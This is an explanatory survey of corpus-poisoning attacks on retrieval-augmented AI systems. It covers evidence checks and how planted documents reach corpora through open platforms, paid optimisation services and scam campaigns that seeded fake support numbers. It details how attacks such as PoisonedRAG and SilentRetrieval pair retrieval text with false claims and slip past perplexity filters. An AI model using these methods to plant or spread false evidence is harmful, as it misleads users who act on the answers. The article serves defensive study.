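# Attacks that make planted material pass an AI system's evidence checks

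## How an AI system decides that it has enough evidence

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches documents and a language model uses them to answer a question. Without retrieval, the model has only what it learned from its training data, which stops at a cut-off date and doesn't include private files. Google's AI Overviews, Bing and Perplexity work roughly this way on the open web, and companies run private versions over their own files.

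The answer then depends on documents that other people write. Anyone who can publish a web page or upload a file to a shared folder may be able to plant a false document where the system will find it, a practice security researchers call corpus poisoning. Many systems now check whether the fetched material is good enough to answer from, and they search again or decline to answer if it isn't. This should help, because a planted document has to pass the check too. Whether it passes depends on what the check examines.

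### From question to answer

The corpus is the collection of documents, private or on the open web, from which the system can fetch. It may hold millions of texts, so the component that searches it, the retriever, has to be fast. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, an early study of attacks on such systems, describe the usual method. One encoder turns the question Q into a list of numbers, another (sometimes the same one) does this for each text T, and the retriever scores the pair by how close the two lists are:

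S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

Here f_Q and f_T are the encoders and Sim is a standard measure of closeness, such as the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The retriever returns the k texts with the highest scores, where k is often five or ten. Some systems then use a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and each returned text together, to reorder the list. The reader, a language model, writes the answer from the top-ranked texts.

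Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) point out in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* that a retriever always returns its k best texts, even if the answer is nowhere in the corpus, whereas a web cache reports a miss when it lacks a page. Because nothing in retrieval signals this failure, systems use an evidence check to catch it. An evidence check is any step at which the system judges whether the retrieved material is good enough to answer from.

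Suppose a user asks what year the fictional Ostrel Bridge opened. The county's register of works gives the correct year, 1934, and a local history page repeats it. Another page describes the bridge's length and designer but gives no date. An attacker adds a page that gives the opening year as 1951.

### What the checks read

Designers have put the check in several places, and its inputs differ accordingly.

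| Kind of check | What it reads | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance grader | The question and one document at a time | Before the answer |
| Sufficiency rater | The question and all the documents together | Before the answer |
| Entailment model | A draft answer and the passage behind it | After the answer |
| Reader's confidence | The reader's own draft answers and word probabilities | During or after the answer |
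| Stopping decision | Everything a search agent has gathered so far | After each search |

Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) brought relevance grading to prominence with *Self-RAG*, in which they trained a language model to write special marks between its sentences. One mark triggers retrieval. The others grade whether a passage is relevant to the question, whether it supports the sentence the model has just written (fully, partly or not at all), and, without regard to the passage, how useful the answer is on a scale of one to five. To train the model to use these marks, the team had GPT-4 label between 4,000 and 20,000 examples of each type, trained a critic model on the labels, and used the critic to annotate the final model's training text. At run time the system writes one continuation per passage and keeps those with the best combined score, so a passage with high grades directly affects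 what the user reads.

In *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024) moved the grading to a separate, much smaller model, which scores each document's relevance to the question. If at least one document scores above an upper threshold, the system trims the documents and answers from them. If every document scores below a lower one, it discards them all and searches the web. Otherwise, it combines the documents with web results.

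*Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yalavarthi, 2026) reports the thresholds used for one benchmark as 0.59 and -0.99, on a scale from -1 to 1. The system discards its documents only when all of them score below the lower threshold, which is almost the lowest possible score. A single document scoring above the upper threshold is enough for the system to accept the whole batch.

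The reproduction also examined what makes the grader score a document highly. The grader approved the documents for 754 of 1,385 questions, and the system answered 78.1 percent of those correctly. On questions about a person's religion, approval was again the most common verdict, yet accuracy across all of them was 5.0 percent, probably because the passages were about the right person but didn't name the religion. Yalavarthi then traced the score back to single words in nine cases. Names affected it most. For a question about Henry Feilden, the word "Henry" added 0.150 when the document was about him and subtracted 0.280 when it was about mitochondria. Nine cases are weak evidence, but they fit the religion result. A grader of this type would probably approve any page that names the Ostrel Bridge, including the one that has no date.

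### Sufficiency

The system has to check whether the documents contain an answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a question Q and a context C as sufficient exactly when there is an answer A′ that is plausible for Q given the information in C. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a date for a question about an opening date. Applying the definition doesn't require knowing the true answer, so a running system can use it, but the context may also be sufficient for a false answer.

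The page on the bridge's length and designer fails this test, and the county register passes. If the context contains both the register and the planted page, it is contradictory and counts as insufficient unless something in it shows how to choose between 1934 and 1951.

To apply the definition at scale, Joren and colleagues had a language model rate contexts automatically and compared its ratings with human labels on 115 cases from standard question-answering benchmarks. They made the cases hard on purpose, and contexts that were insufficient to answer a question often mentioned the person or place in it. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human label in 93.0 percent of cases when its prompt included one worked example, and in 87.0 percent without the example. Because the sample was small, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way. The test did not include documents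 that an attacker had tampered with.

The same test included an entailment model, which labels whether a text supports, contradicts or is neutral towards a statement. Even with the benchmark's correct answer as an extra input, it scored only 82.6 percent. When it called a context sufficient, it was right 93.8 percent of the time, but it missed over a quarter of the sufficient contexts. A context can be sufficient without entailing the given answer, because sufficiency requires only that it support some answer.

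In a live system, an entailment model can run only once there is a candidate answer to check. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) describes a system in which the reader first answers from memory, with no documents. The entailment model then compares each retrieved passage with the statement that this answer is correct, and the system abstains if any passage contradicts that statement. More commonly, the statement comes from the reader's draft, and the entailment model checks whether the cited passage supports it.

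A simpler option is to tell the model to decline to answer when the documents don't contain enough evidence. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested this in a small pilot with three-part questions and reference material that covered only some of the parts. Without the instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71 percent of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90 percent. Adding an instruction to answer only from the material reduced these rates to zero and 6 percent, respectively.

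Chen and colleagues got far worse results when they told 12 open models, with between 135 million and 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. On 300 records with insufficient evidence, the models answered anyway in 40.0 to 99.3 percent of cases. They also refused to answer up to 29.7 percent of the records that had sufficient evidence. Larger models were not always better, since Qwen3-32B answered more of the insufficient records than Qwen3-14B.

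The difference probably comes from how each study made the evidence incomplete. Mohammadi left out whole topics, such as the English test score in a question about university admission. Chen and colleagues made evidence that was nearly sufficient, for instance by replacing a needed passage with a related one, so many of the right names remained. Gaps of this second kind are harder to notice. Instructing a system to abstain also does not address the separate problem that evidence can be, in Setiawan's terms, sufficient without being correct.

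The reader's confidence is another possible signal. Joren and colleagues measured it in open models by sampling 20 answers to a question and then having the model rate five times whether an answer was right. Other methods find the least probable word in the answer, or group several sampled answers by meaning and measure how much they vary. All of these partly measure what the model already remembers. Chen and colleagues compared them on invented news stories, where memory doesn't help. Four methods that start from a generated answer ranked the sufficient evidence above the insufficient between 50.3 and 52.0 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger one might do better. Still, a reader's confidence about the Ostrel Bridge would be of very little use to the system.

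### When a search agent stops

In many newer systems, an agent searches repeatedly, reading the results of each query before choosing whether to search again or answer. *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, models this as a policy that picks either a new query or "stop" after each result, up to a fixed number of searches. Deciding to stop therefore acts as an evidence check, even if no one designed it as one.

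*HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) gives an agent an explicit rule for deciding when it has enough evidence. The method breaks a question into the facts it requires, one per step of reasoning. A small verifier compares every retrieved sentence with every required fact and labels each pair a match, a partial match or no match. The agent stops once every fact has a match. The method keeps the best label it has seen for each fact and has no label for contradiction, so a later document cannot undo a match by contradicting an earlier one.

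In *How Harnesses Reshape Agentic Search*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the harness, the ordinary program code around the model, to track confirmed evidence and remaining gaps and to offer the model only the actions that fit them. During training, a frozen copy of the model received extra information about how much of the reference evidence the agent had found and whether it could safely stop, and the agent learned to match that copy's choices. With a 27-billion-parameter model, the method found an average of 79.8 percent of the reference evidence across five benchmarks, at least 11.2 percentage points more than any other method tested on the same model.

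Without such help, agents often search too long or stop too early. In Roh and Han's tests, an agent built on a 3-billion-parameter model used up its search budget on 78 to 88 percent of questions. One built on a 7-billion-parameter model stopped before the verifier had matched every required fact on 51 to 79 percent of questions, depending on the benchmark. Making it continue in those cases raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 16.2 to 32.3 percent. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a similar figure from an earlier study, SeekBench, in which trained search agents answered before they had sufficient evidence in 76.5 percent of runs.

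Poor judgement only partly explains why agents fail to stop searching when they should. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents a search tool that had silently failed. The agents labelled its results useless 97 to 100 percent of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven stopped to answer on at most 7 percent of questions and nearly always kept searching on the rest. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose to answer only one of 284 such questions, but got 114 right when the researchers forced it to answer at that point. Adding a stopping rule to the prompt helped only partly. The agents reliably stopped in response to the evidence only when the harness removed every option except answering after the fifth useless result.

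The documents in that experiment were useless rather than false, but the lesson seems to apply to security too. A model may flag a suspicious page and then use it anyway, so flagging protects the user only if something makes the system act on the flag.

### The check as a rule

Most of these designs fit one rule. Let q be the question, E the set of documents, s(q, E) a score for how good the evidence is, and τ a threshold:

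answer if s(q, E) ≥ τ; otherwise search again or abstain.

A yes-or-no rater is the special case in which s takes only two values. Corrective RAG has two thresholds instead of one.

The score has to require little computation, because the system calculates it for every question. Chen and colleagues built a scorer, RINSE, that runs on a single graphics processor and uses only the question and the documents. It adds up three measurements with equal weight, after correcting each for the number of documents. The first is how well the documents cover each fragment of the question. The second is whether any passage contains a stretch of text that a small question-answering model scores higher than "no answer". The third comes from the internal state of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that is given the five most relevant passages together.

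RINSE takes 36.5 milliseconds for a typical question. Given a sufficient and an insufficient version of the same case, it scored the sufficient one higher 83.7 percent of the time, compared with 74.6 percent for the relevance grader from Self-RAG and 78.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna using Joren and colleagues' prompt. The comparison with GPT-6 Luna is a little unfair because its verdicts were only yes or no, so they often tied, and each tie counted as half.

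Ranking pairs is easier than deciding single cases. When Chen and colleagues used RINSE as a gate for their 12 models, the share of insufficient records that the models answered fell from 63.6 to 51.1 percent, but the share of sufficient records they answered also fell, from 86.1 to 78.3 percent. Raising the threshold τ would block more bad evidence but lose more good answers, so the best setting depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

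Test results for such scorers also depend heavily on how the testers create cases with insufficient evidence. On one benchmark, counting how many of the question's words appear in the passage separated answerable questions from unrelated ones 99.3 percent of the time. The score was 57.3 percent with unanswerable questions that people had written about the same passage. An attacker can easily supply matching words, so a high score on the test with unrelated questions is weak evidence that a scorer would resist an attack.

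### The attacker's task

The attacker considered here can only add documents to the corpus, and cannot change the model, the user's question or the documents already there. Tran, Dang and colleagues call this insert-only access in their survey of attacks and defences, *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), and also assume that the attacker cannot read the corpus. They include inserting text into an open wiki page, although strictly this changes an existing page. What the attacker knows about the rest of the system varies. In Zou and colleagues' white-box setting, the attacker has the retriever's parameters, which is realistic when a company uses a public retriever. In the black-box setting, the attacker can neither inspect nor query the retriever. An adaptive attacker also knows the defence and writes the planted material to get past it.

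The planted documents discussed here contain false evidence. Hidden commands to the model, known as prompt injection, can arrive by the same route but work differently.

Zou and colleagues' attacker picks a set of M target questions and a false target answer for each. The attack success rate is the share of those questions on which the system gives the target answer:

ASR = (number of target questions answered with the target answer) / M

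One study planted five texts per question in a corpus of about 2.7 million clean ones and, in its black-box setting, reached an attack success rate of 97 percent on one benchmark. It derived two conditions for a planted text: the retriever must return it, and the reader must give the target answer when working from it. A text that only repeats the question can meet the first condition but not the second, because it matches the question perfectly but contains no answer.

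A system with a reranker and an evidence check adds two more, which makes four:

1. The retriever returns the planted document.
2. The reranker keeps it on the short list.
3. The evidence check passes a set of documents that includes it.
4. The reader's answer follows it rather than the other documents.

The chance that all four hold is a product in which each factor assumes that the earlier conditions have held. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the retriever returns the false page about the Ostrel Bridge with probability 0.9. Given that, the reranker keeps it with probability 0.8; given both, the check passes the set with probability 0.7; and given all three, the reader answers "1951" with probability 0.5. Then

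0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.252,

or about 0.25. Out of 100 such attacks, 90 would reach the reranker, 72 the check and about 50 the reader, and about 25 users would get the wrong year. Halving any one factor halves the result. A check that passed the planted set with probability 0.35 instead of 0.7 would bring it down to about 13 in 100, with the retriever as easy to fool as before.

The factors have to be conditional probabilities because the stages favor some of the same features. A page that names the bridge and repeats the words of the question will tend to score well with both the retriever and a relevance grader. Pass rates from separate experiments on different documents therefore cannot simply be multiplied, and the true combined rate may be much higher than their product. Repeated searching complicates the calculation further, because an agent whose evidence fails its own check searches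 again, which gives the planted page another chance to be retrieved.

The attack success rate also leaves out the harm done when an attack keeps the system from answering. If the system retrieves both the planted page and the county register, and the check correctly finds that they contradict each other, the system may abstain. This counts as a failed attack, but the user still does not learn that the bridge opened in 1934.

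## How planted documents enter the sources an AI system reads

A retriever can return the false page about the Ostrel Bridge only if that page is already in the corpus. Depending on who controls the source it must appear in, an attacker may be able to add the page in ten minutes for free or may need a stolen password.

### Routes and gatekeepers

| Route | What the attacker needs | Who can refuse the document, and when |
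|---|---|---|
| New site on the open web | A site that search engines index | The search engine, when it indexes or ranks the page |
| Forum, wiki or publishing platform | An account | The platform's reviewers or moderators, before or after the post appears |
| Someone else's trusted site | A security hole in that site | The site's owner, on noticing the intrusion |
| Shared company store | Permission to upload, or the account of someone who has it | The store's administrator at upload, or whoever builds the index |
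| Automatic feed | A way to get an item past the feed's supplier | The supplier before sending, or the subscriber on import |

On the open web, the operator of the AI system can also exclude a site altogether.

Anyone can publish a web page, but an AI search tool will read it only if a search engine ranks it well, and a new site may never rank that high. Posting on a site that search engines already favor is often easier. For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), Liu, Hong and colleagues put 120 questions to ten AI search tools, four English-language and six Chinese, and recorded 17,211 citations. On average, 8.2 of the ten sites each tool cited most let ordinary users publish. The team then tried to open accounts and post harmless texts on 22 publishing platforms. Fifteen had low or medium barriers to both, and 18 reviewed posts within minutes or not at all. Reddit was harder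 because it expects users to have a record of well-received posts, and its communities are strict about deleting posts. Yahoo takes articles only from partner media.

Moderators often act after publication, which may be too late. Liu and colleagues deleted their own test articles after 11 days, but the Chinese assistant Doubao kept citing deleted material for the remaining four days of the test. Some false material also survives for years. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) describes an editor of the Chinese Wikipedia whose hundreds of invented articles on Russian history went unnoticed for over a decade.

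A private document store is harder to enter. Studies of attacks on RAG usually assume write access, which Zhang and colleagues consider often unrealistic for such stores. An outsider would need a dishonest employee, a stolen account or a process that files incoming material automatically, such as one that adds customers' attachments to a support archive. Feeds can be easier to enter, because a company that subscribes to product data or regulations typically decides once to trust the supplier and then accepts later items without reading them.

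An attacker can plant an official-looking amendment by any of these routes. Suppose a forged notice in the county's style announces that a survey has corrected the Ostrel Bridge's opening year from 1934 to 1951. A page that only stated the false year would contradict the register, and under Joren and colleagues' definition, an unresolved contradiction makes the evidence insufficient. The notice gives the system a reason to prefer 1951, so the system may resolve the contradiction by accepting that year. The county could expose the forgery at once, but only if someone asked. The system could also block the notice by refusing amendments without verifiable provenance.

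Most of the field evidence comes from the open web, where outsiders can see both the planted page and the AI system's answer. A company's internal documents and the answers drawn from them are usually not public.

### Experiments by researchers

In April 2026 Liu and colleagues published 27 articles, one on each of three topics on each of nine platforms, including Medium, YouTube and the Chinese sites Zhihu, Sohu and CSDN. The topics were an invented engineering concept called the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented ergonomic keyboard, and the real debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. Each article contained made-up names and figures that the team could recognize in an answer. The researchers then queried all ten tools every day for a week.

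| Topic | Tools that cited an article | Answers with a citation* | Answers repeating a made-up detail* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Real debate | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

*Counted for each tool from the day it first cited an article on the topic.

ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity all cited the invented concept, as did Doubao, Kimi, Wenxin and Yuanbao. Qwen did not cite it but did cite articles on the other two topics, and DeepSeek cited none of the articles. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026), in Search Engine Journal, reports that on the English-language side four tools cited the concept and the other topics were mostly unsuccessful. The percentages in the table overstate the attack's success because they leave out tools that never cited an article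 and the days before a tool first did. Across all 1,004 answers, 17.5 percent cited an article and 7.5 percent repeated a made-up detail.

An answer can also cite a page without adopting its claims. After Perplexity began citing the concept, it did so in 37.1 percent of answers but never repeated a made-up detail, whereas Doubao repeated one in 65.7 percent.

The concept probably did best because no other page discussed it. The debate already had plenty of coverage, and the keyboard, although invented, competed with real ones when the question was about what to buy. The results for ten more invented topics, with three posts each, fit this explanation. The tools repeated made-up details about nine of them, in 28.8 percent of all answers. The tenth, a scented storage box, apparently failed because the tools misread its name.

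A data void is a subject on which the web has little or no information. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) describes creating one by coining a term or by attaching an invented claim to a recent event, such as the claim that small aircraft at an airshow are always red. Either way, the attacker also has to get people to ask about the term or claim, for instance by spreading it on social media. The bridge's opening year is a different kind of target because the county register already records it. An attack on it would therefore probably succeed less often than attacks on invented topics.

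Where attackers publish seems to matter more than how much they publish. Liu and colleagues wrote matched pairs of articles about five little-known travel destinations and put one of each pair on a platform the AI tools often cited. That article surfaced first every time. On the less-cited platforms, it took at least 20 posts for anything to surface, and a self-hosted WordPress site was still uncited a week after 40 posts.

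A personal website can still be enough to get a planted claim into AI answers. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his own website that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters, and within a day ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the claim. His site may have had a better standing with search engines than a new one would, and there were no competing rankings.

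Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in fake papers (interview in Scientific American, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*). The papers stated openly that they were made up. According to NDTV, ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity still presented the condition as real, and researchers in India cited the fake papers in a study in the journal *Cureus*. The chatbots' answers began to change after she publicized the experiment. It's less clear how the condition reached their answers, because a model may repeat text from its training data or from a page it has just fetched.

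AI search tools can treat the same page differently. The Decoder tested them with a parody article about mitochondria that mentions "Kyloren syndrome", named after a Star Wars character. Google's AI Overview presented the syndrome as medical fact, ChatGPT's search noted that the article was satire, and Perplexity didn't cite it.

None of these tests can show whether an evidence check ran, because outsiders see only the question, the answer and the citations. A tool that cites a planted page may have run a check that the page passed, or it may have no check. If the tool doesn't cite the page, the search engine may have missed it, the reranker may have dropped it, or a check may have rejected it.

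Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech separated some of these stages by running open-source research agents on their own machines. As in SearchGEO's simulated web attacks, they put nothing false on the live web. They placed software between the agent and the search engine. Whenever a search returned a chosen page, usually a Reddit thread, the software added a short recommendation for an invented product or business, as if a user had posted a comment. If the search didn't return the page, the attack had no effect.

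The team asked 176 questions on 11 topics. When they added about 13 words to one page per topic, the agents retrieved the altered page in 57 to 76 percent of runs, depending on the agent, and 22 to 37 percent of all reports mentioned the invented name. The attacker does not need to guess the user's wording, because they pick a page that comes up for many versions of a question. When the agents read whole threads, the planted text made up at most 4 percent of what they retrieved, but 30 to 53 percent of the reports that drew on an altered thread still mentioned the name.

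These figures are limited because the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and the simulation assumed that the comment would survive moderation and that the search engine would pick it up. The topic also mattered, as searches about weight-loss supplements never returned the altered page, probably because health authorities' sites dominate the results. In a separate test with 460 more varied questions about medical supplements, 10 percent of reports mentioned a compound that doesn't exist.

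The choice of sources can close this route almost entirely. On the same 176 questions, user-generated pages made up 12.1 percent of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4 percent of those from OpenAI's Deep Research. When Zhang and colleagues blocked such pages in one open agent, a language model's average rating of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They caution that the rating mostly reflects writing quality, so the reports could easily lose first-hand advice without scoring lower.

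### Generative engine optimization

An industry now sells companies generative engine optimization (GEO), the practice of writing and placing pages so that AI systems will cite them. Most GEO is ordinary marketing, but the same service also works for false claims.

Liu and colleagues found 13 providers, whose English-language services had starting prices of $29 to $2,500 a month. They then paid one vendor $14 to promote an imaging technique they had invented. Within 28 minutes the vendor had put 13 posts on five Chinese platforms, using accounts that had earlier posted about unrelated businesses. An hour later Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its made-up details. A single purchase on a topic with no competition can't establish how often such services succeed, but it does show that the attacker needs little skill and that a rule against new accounts would not have stopped these posts.

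### Real campaigns

Many of the known campaigns plant false contact details. A company's support number makes a good target because the answer is short and the user acts on it immediately. Gizmodo reported that the security company Aurascape had found scammers' numbers in answers from Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. According to Aurascape's press release, carried by AM 920 The Answer as *Aurascape Researchers Expose New AI Attack*, the scammers uploaded documents to compromised government and university sites and filled YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews with airline names and fraudulent numbers. In several of Aurascape's tests, the AI systems drew on the planted pages but still gave the correct airline number.

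Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* describes how planted PDFs put a scammer's phone number into an AI Overview as a "key contact", next to genuine advice. Scammers' numbers appeared in search results for Apple Pay, Venmo and Cash App support, and the scammers targeted people trying to report fraud.

In September 2026 security researchers described another campaign of fake support contacts, which they named Dark Sourcery. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) appears to cover the same campaign. It reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI sent consumers to fake call centers for airlines, travel platforms and banks.

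Other campaigns aim to change a person's reputation or influence politics. Dupré (2026) reports in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* that, according to the FBI, an Oregon man used manipulated AI Overviews to pass as an NFL player, and he and a partner took $1.3 million from dozens of women. Ynetnews' *From Russia to Iran* covers a report by NewsGuard, which rates news sites, on how propaganda is planted for chatbots, including by a Russian network called Pravda. Moderators of Reddit communities on medical supplements, giving their side of the Cornell Tech team's account, acknowledged that people were already trying to plant comments for AI systems and changed their moderation in response.

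A false website can also mislead an AI system when nothing suggests that its maker had AI in mind. *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (Elliott, 2026) describes how a real company's fictional website fed Google's AI answers and convinced Elliott for a time that he had missed something major in his own reporting. Evidence from outside the website showed that the phone numbers listed for the supposed multinational oil storage company also belonged to a Houston baklava caterer and a Dallas-area taxi service.

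The campaigns that victims and investigators notice are the successful ones. Nobody outside the scam operations knows how many planted PDFs never reached an answer, so a success rate can't be calculated from these cases. TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reports that the scam-checking service Ask Silver found fake shops in AI-generated answers, but this doesn't show how many other fake shops never reached one. Ask Silver may also gain from alarming results.

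## How planted documents win high scores from retrievers and rerankers

Once the false page about the Ostrel Bridge is in the corpus, it still has to be among the few documents passed to the reader. The retriever and the reranker select those documents by how well they fit the question, not by whether they are true.

### What similarity measures

A retriever compares vectors of hundreds of numbers each, but three numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the question about the bridge's opening year becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the documents become the invented vectors below. All of these vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity of any two is the sum of the products of the numbers in the same position.

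| Document | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Planted page (1951) | (0.80, 0.60, 0) | 0.96 |
| County register (1934) | (0.48, 0.80, 0.36) | 0.93 |
| Page on length and designer | (0.60, 0.64, 0.48) | 0.87 |

With k = 2, the reader gets the planted page and the register. The planted page ranks first because its author wrote it for this one question, while the register also covers other matters. Correcting the planted page's date would barely change its vector, since retrievers learn to match subjects and meanings. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) argue that no defence at the retrieval stage can reject a document stating that the capital of France is Berlin, because a retriever has no information about which capital is correct.

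A document can score well without making a claim. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted five documents for each of 623 user questions, and each document contained only the question. A small neural retriever ranked at least one of the five in the top ten for every question.

### A document in two parts

A document that only repeats the question wins a place but gives the reader nothing to answer with. In 2024 Zou and colleagues dealt with this by treating the attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for the set of planted texts Γ that maximises

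(1/M) · Σᵢ 1[ LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ ]

Here D is the clean corpus, E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ) is the set of k texts retrieved for question Qᵢ once the planted texts Γ are added, and Rᵢ is the false target answer. The bracket equals 1 when the reader gives that answer and 0 otherwise, so the whole expression is the attack success rate.

The attacker can't solve this directly without access to the corpus and the reader. PoisonedRAG therefore splits each planted text P into two parts, P = S ⊕ I, where ⊕ means joining them end to end. Part I is a short passage that states the false claim. Part S exists only to secure retrieval. In the black-box setting S is simply the question, because no text is more similar to a question than the question itself. In the white-box setting, the attacker searches for the wording that brings the whole text closest to the question:

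S = argmax over S′ of Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(S′ ⊕ I))

The search uses the retriever's gradient, which shows how changing each word would affect the score.

Zou and colleagues also planted each part alone. The table gives the share of the five retrieved texts that were planted, followed by the attack success rate.

| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100%, 3% | 100%, 6% | 100%, 2% |
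| False claim only | 48%, 69% | 99%, 100% | 36%, 57% |
| Both (black-box) | 96%, 97% | 100%, 99% | 89%, 91% |

The three benchmarks had between 2.7 and 8.8 million clean texts. Across eight language models, the black-box attack succeeded on 88 to 99 percent of questions. The result is usually summarized as about 90 percent success with five planted texts per question among millions.

On HotpotQA, passages containing the false claim ranked in the top five nearly every time without part S, because a plain passage on the right subject was already similar enough to the question. A defence that looks for traces of part S would have found none in these passages.

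The high success rates are less alarming than they first seem because the attacker planted five texts per question and the system retrieved five, so the language model usually received only planted text. The experiment shows that language models of that time relied on retrieved documents that all agreed with each other. It provides little evidence of what happens when the model also receives a genuine source, such as the county register.

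### Retrieval, influence and natural wording

Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, made the test harder by allowing only one planted document per question. GPT-4 judged whether the answer endorsed the false claim, whereas Zou and colleagues had counted any answer containing the target words. Under these rules, PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions was 48.2 percent.

Qian also measured perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text's words poorly. Odd strings of words chosen for their effect on a retriever tend to have high perplexity. Two of the other attacks in the comparison optimise retrieval and one other property, which is wording for GASLITE and the effect on the answer for Joint-GCG. SilentRetrieval is designed to optimise all three. It edits a real passage on the subject to raise its similarity to the question while limiting its perplexity, then adds the false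 claim in a matching style.

| Attack | Planted document in top ten | Answer endorses false claim | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 78.6% | 48.2% | 412.6 |
| GASLITE | 76.8% | 44.1% | 38.6 |
| Joint-GCG | 81.2% | 62.8% | 156.3 |
| SilentRetrieval | 84.6% | 57.5% | 32.4 |

Ordinary passages in this corpus had an average perplexity of 28.4. Joint-GCG changed the most answers, but its passages had nearly five times the perplexity of SilentRetrieval's.

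Adding a false claim to a document can lower its rank. When Qian added the claim to passages without first editing them for retrieval, only 38.2 percent of the documents stayed in the top ten, even though each passage had been the best match for its question. Requiring natural wording had a smaller effect. Lowering the perplexity limit from 50 to 30 reduced the top-ten rate from 84.6 to 76.3 percent, and raising it to 80 increased the rate only to 87.9 percent.

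Competition from honest documents weakened the attack more. As the corpus grew from 100,000 to 21 million passages, the top-ten rate fell from 86.4 to 74.2 percent and the success rate from 59.8 to 41.5 percent. The success rate fell more, probably because more honest passages on the subject also reached the reader model. Against five retrievers the attack was not built for, the top-ten rate averaged 64.7 percent and the success rate 39.3 percent.

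These success rates may be somewhat too high. The judge counted 21.3 percent of answers as endorsing the target even when the planted document didn't contain the false claim. The readers were small or old models, such as Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, and stronger ones might resist better. Well-known facts such as the speed of light were harder to overturn, because the models relied on their own knowledge instead of the document.

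*Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines two practical obstacles that earlier tests had mostly avoided. Systems usually cut long documents into chunks before indexing them, which can separate the text that secures retrieval from the text that carries the claim. Users also word their questions in ways the attacker didn't expect. When the researchers reworded the questions, earlier attacks that already did poorly under realistic chunking lost another 40 to 50 percent, while the Confundo attack lost 7 percent.

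The method trains a small language model to write planted texts and rewards it for four things: getting the texts retrieved, influencing the answer, sounding natural, and still working when the texts are split or reworded. On questions about the Harry Potter books, a single planted text of about 30 words succeeded 88 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the best earlier attack. Success rates were between 86 and 92 percent across several models that answer from the retrieved text, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team then removed one reward at a time.

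| Reward removed | Planted text retrieved | Attack success* | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 88% | 13.1 |
| Retrieval | 66% | 61% | 46.1 |
| Influence on the answer | 5% | 6% | 8.7 |
| Natural wording | 93% | 72% | 64.1 |
| Splitting and rewording | 91% | 59% | 20.7 |

*With Llama 3 8B as the reader.

Removing the reward for natural wording lowered the success rate from 88 to 72 percent, when it should have raised it if natural wording made the attack weaker. This result and Qian's small losses from a tighter perplexity limit suggest that the strange wording of the older attacks came mainly from how they searched for words, and that an attacker loses little by writing normally. The row for influence is odd, since retrieval also collapsed. Training may have drifted towards very fluent text that had little to do with the question.

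The Harry Potter questions probably favored the attacker. One asks which house now has the ball in a match. The answer depends on a single moment in the story, so the reader can't easily recall it, and few other passages would contradict a planted one. On a set of news questions, the attack was also the strongest of those tested.

### Filters for unnatural wording

The simplest defence is to discard any document whose perplexity is above a threshold. With a threshold of 50, Qian's filter caught 94.2 percent of Joint-GCG's documents but only 8.7 percent of SilentRetrieval's. About 5 percent of ordinary passages had a perplexity of 48.6 or more, so the filter would also discard nearly 5 percent of them.

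People did a little better than the filter. Ten annotators with experience in language research rated documents for suspiciousness, and their combined ratings flagged 14.7 percent of SilentRetrieval's documents, 56.7 percent of PoisonedRAG's and 7.3 percent of genuine documents. In a sample this size, the difference between SilentRetrieval's documents and genuine ones could be due to chance.

Planted documents can even have lower perplexity than honest ones. When Pathmanathan and colleagues inserted the plain question into ordinary documents, average perplexity fell from 143 to 119 on one benchmark and to 100 on another, so any threshold that caught these documents would also have discarded a larger number of honest ones. Qian's much higher figure for PoisonedRAG may come from the white-box version, where words chosen by gradient replace the question. The two studies' figures aren't directly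 comparable, because their honest texts differ so much in perplexity.

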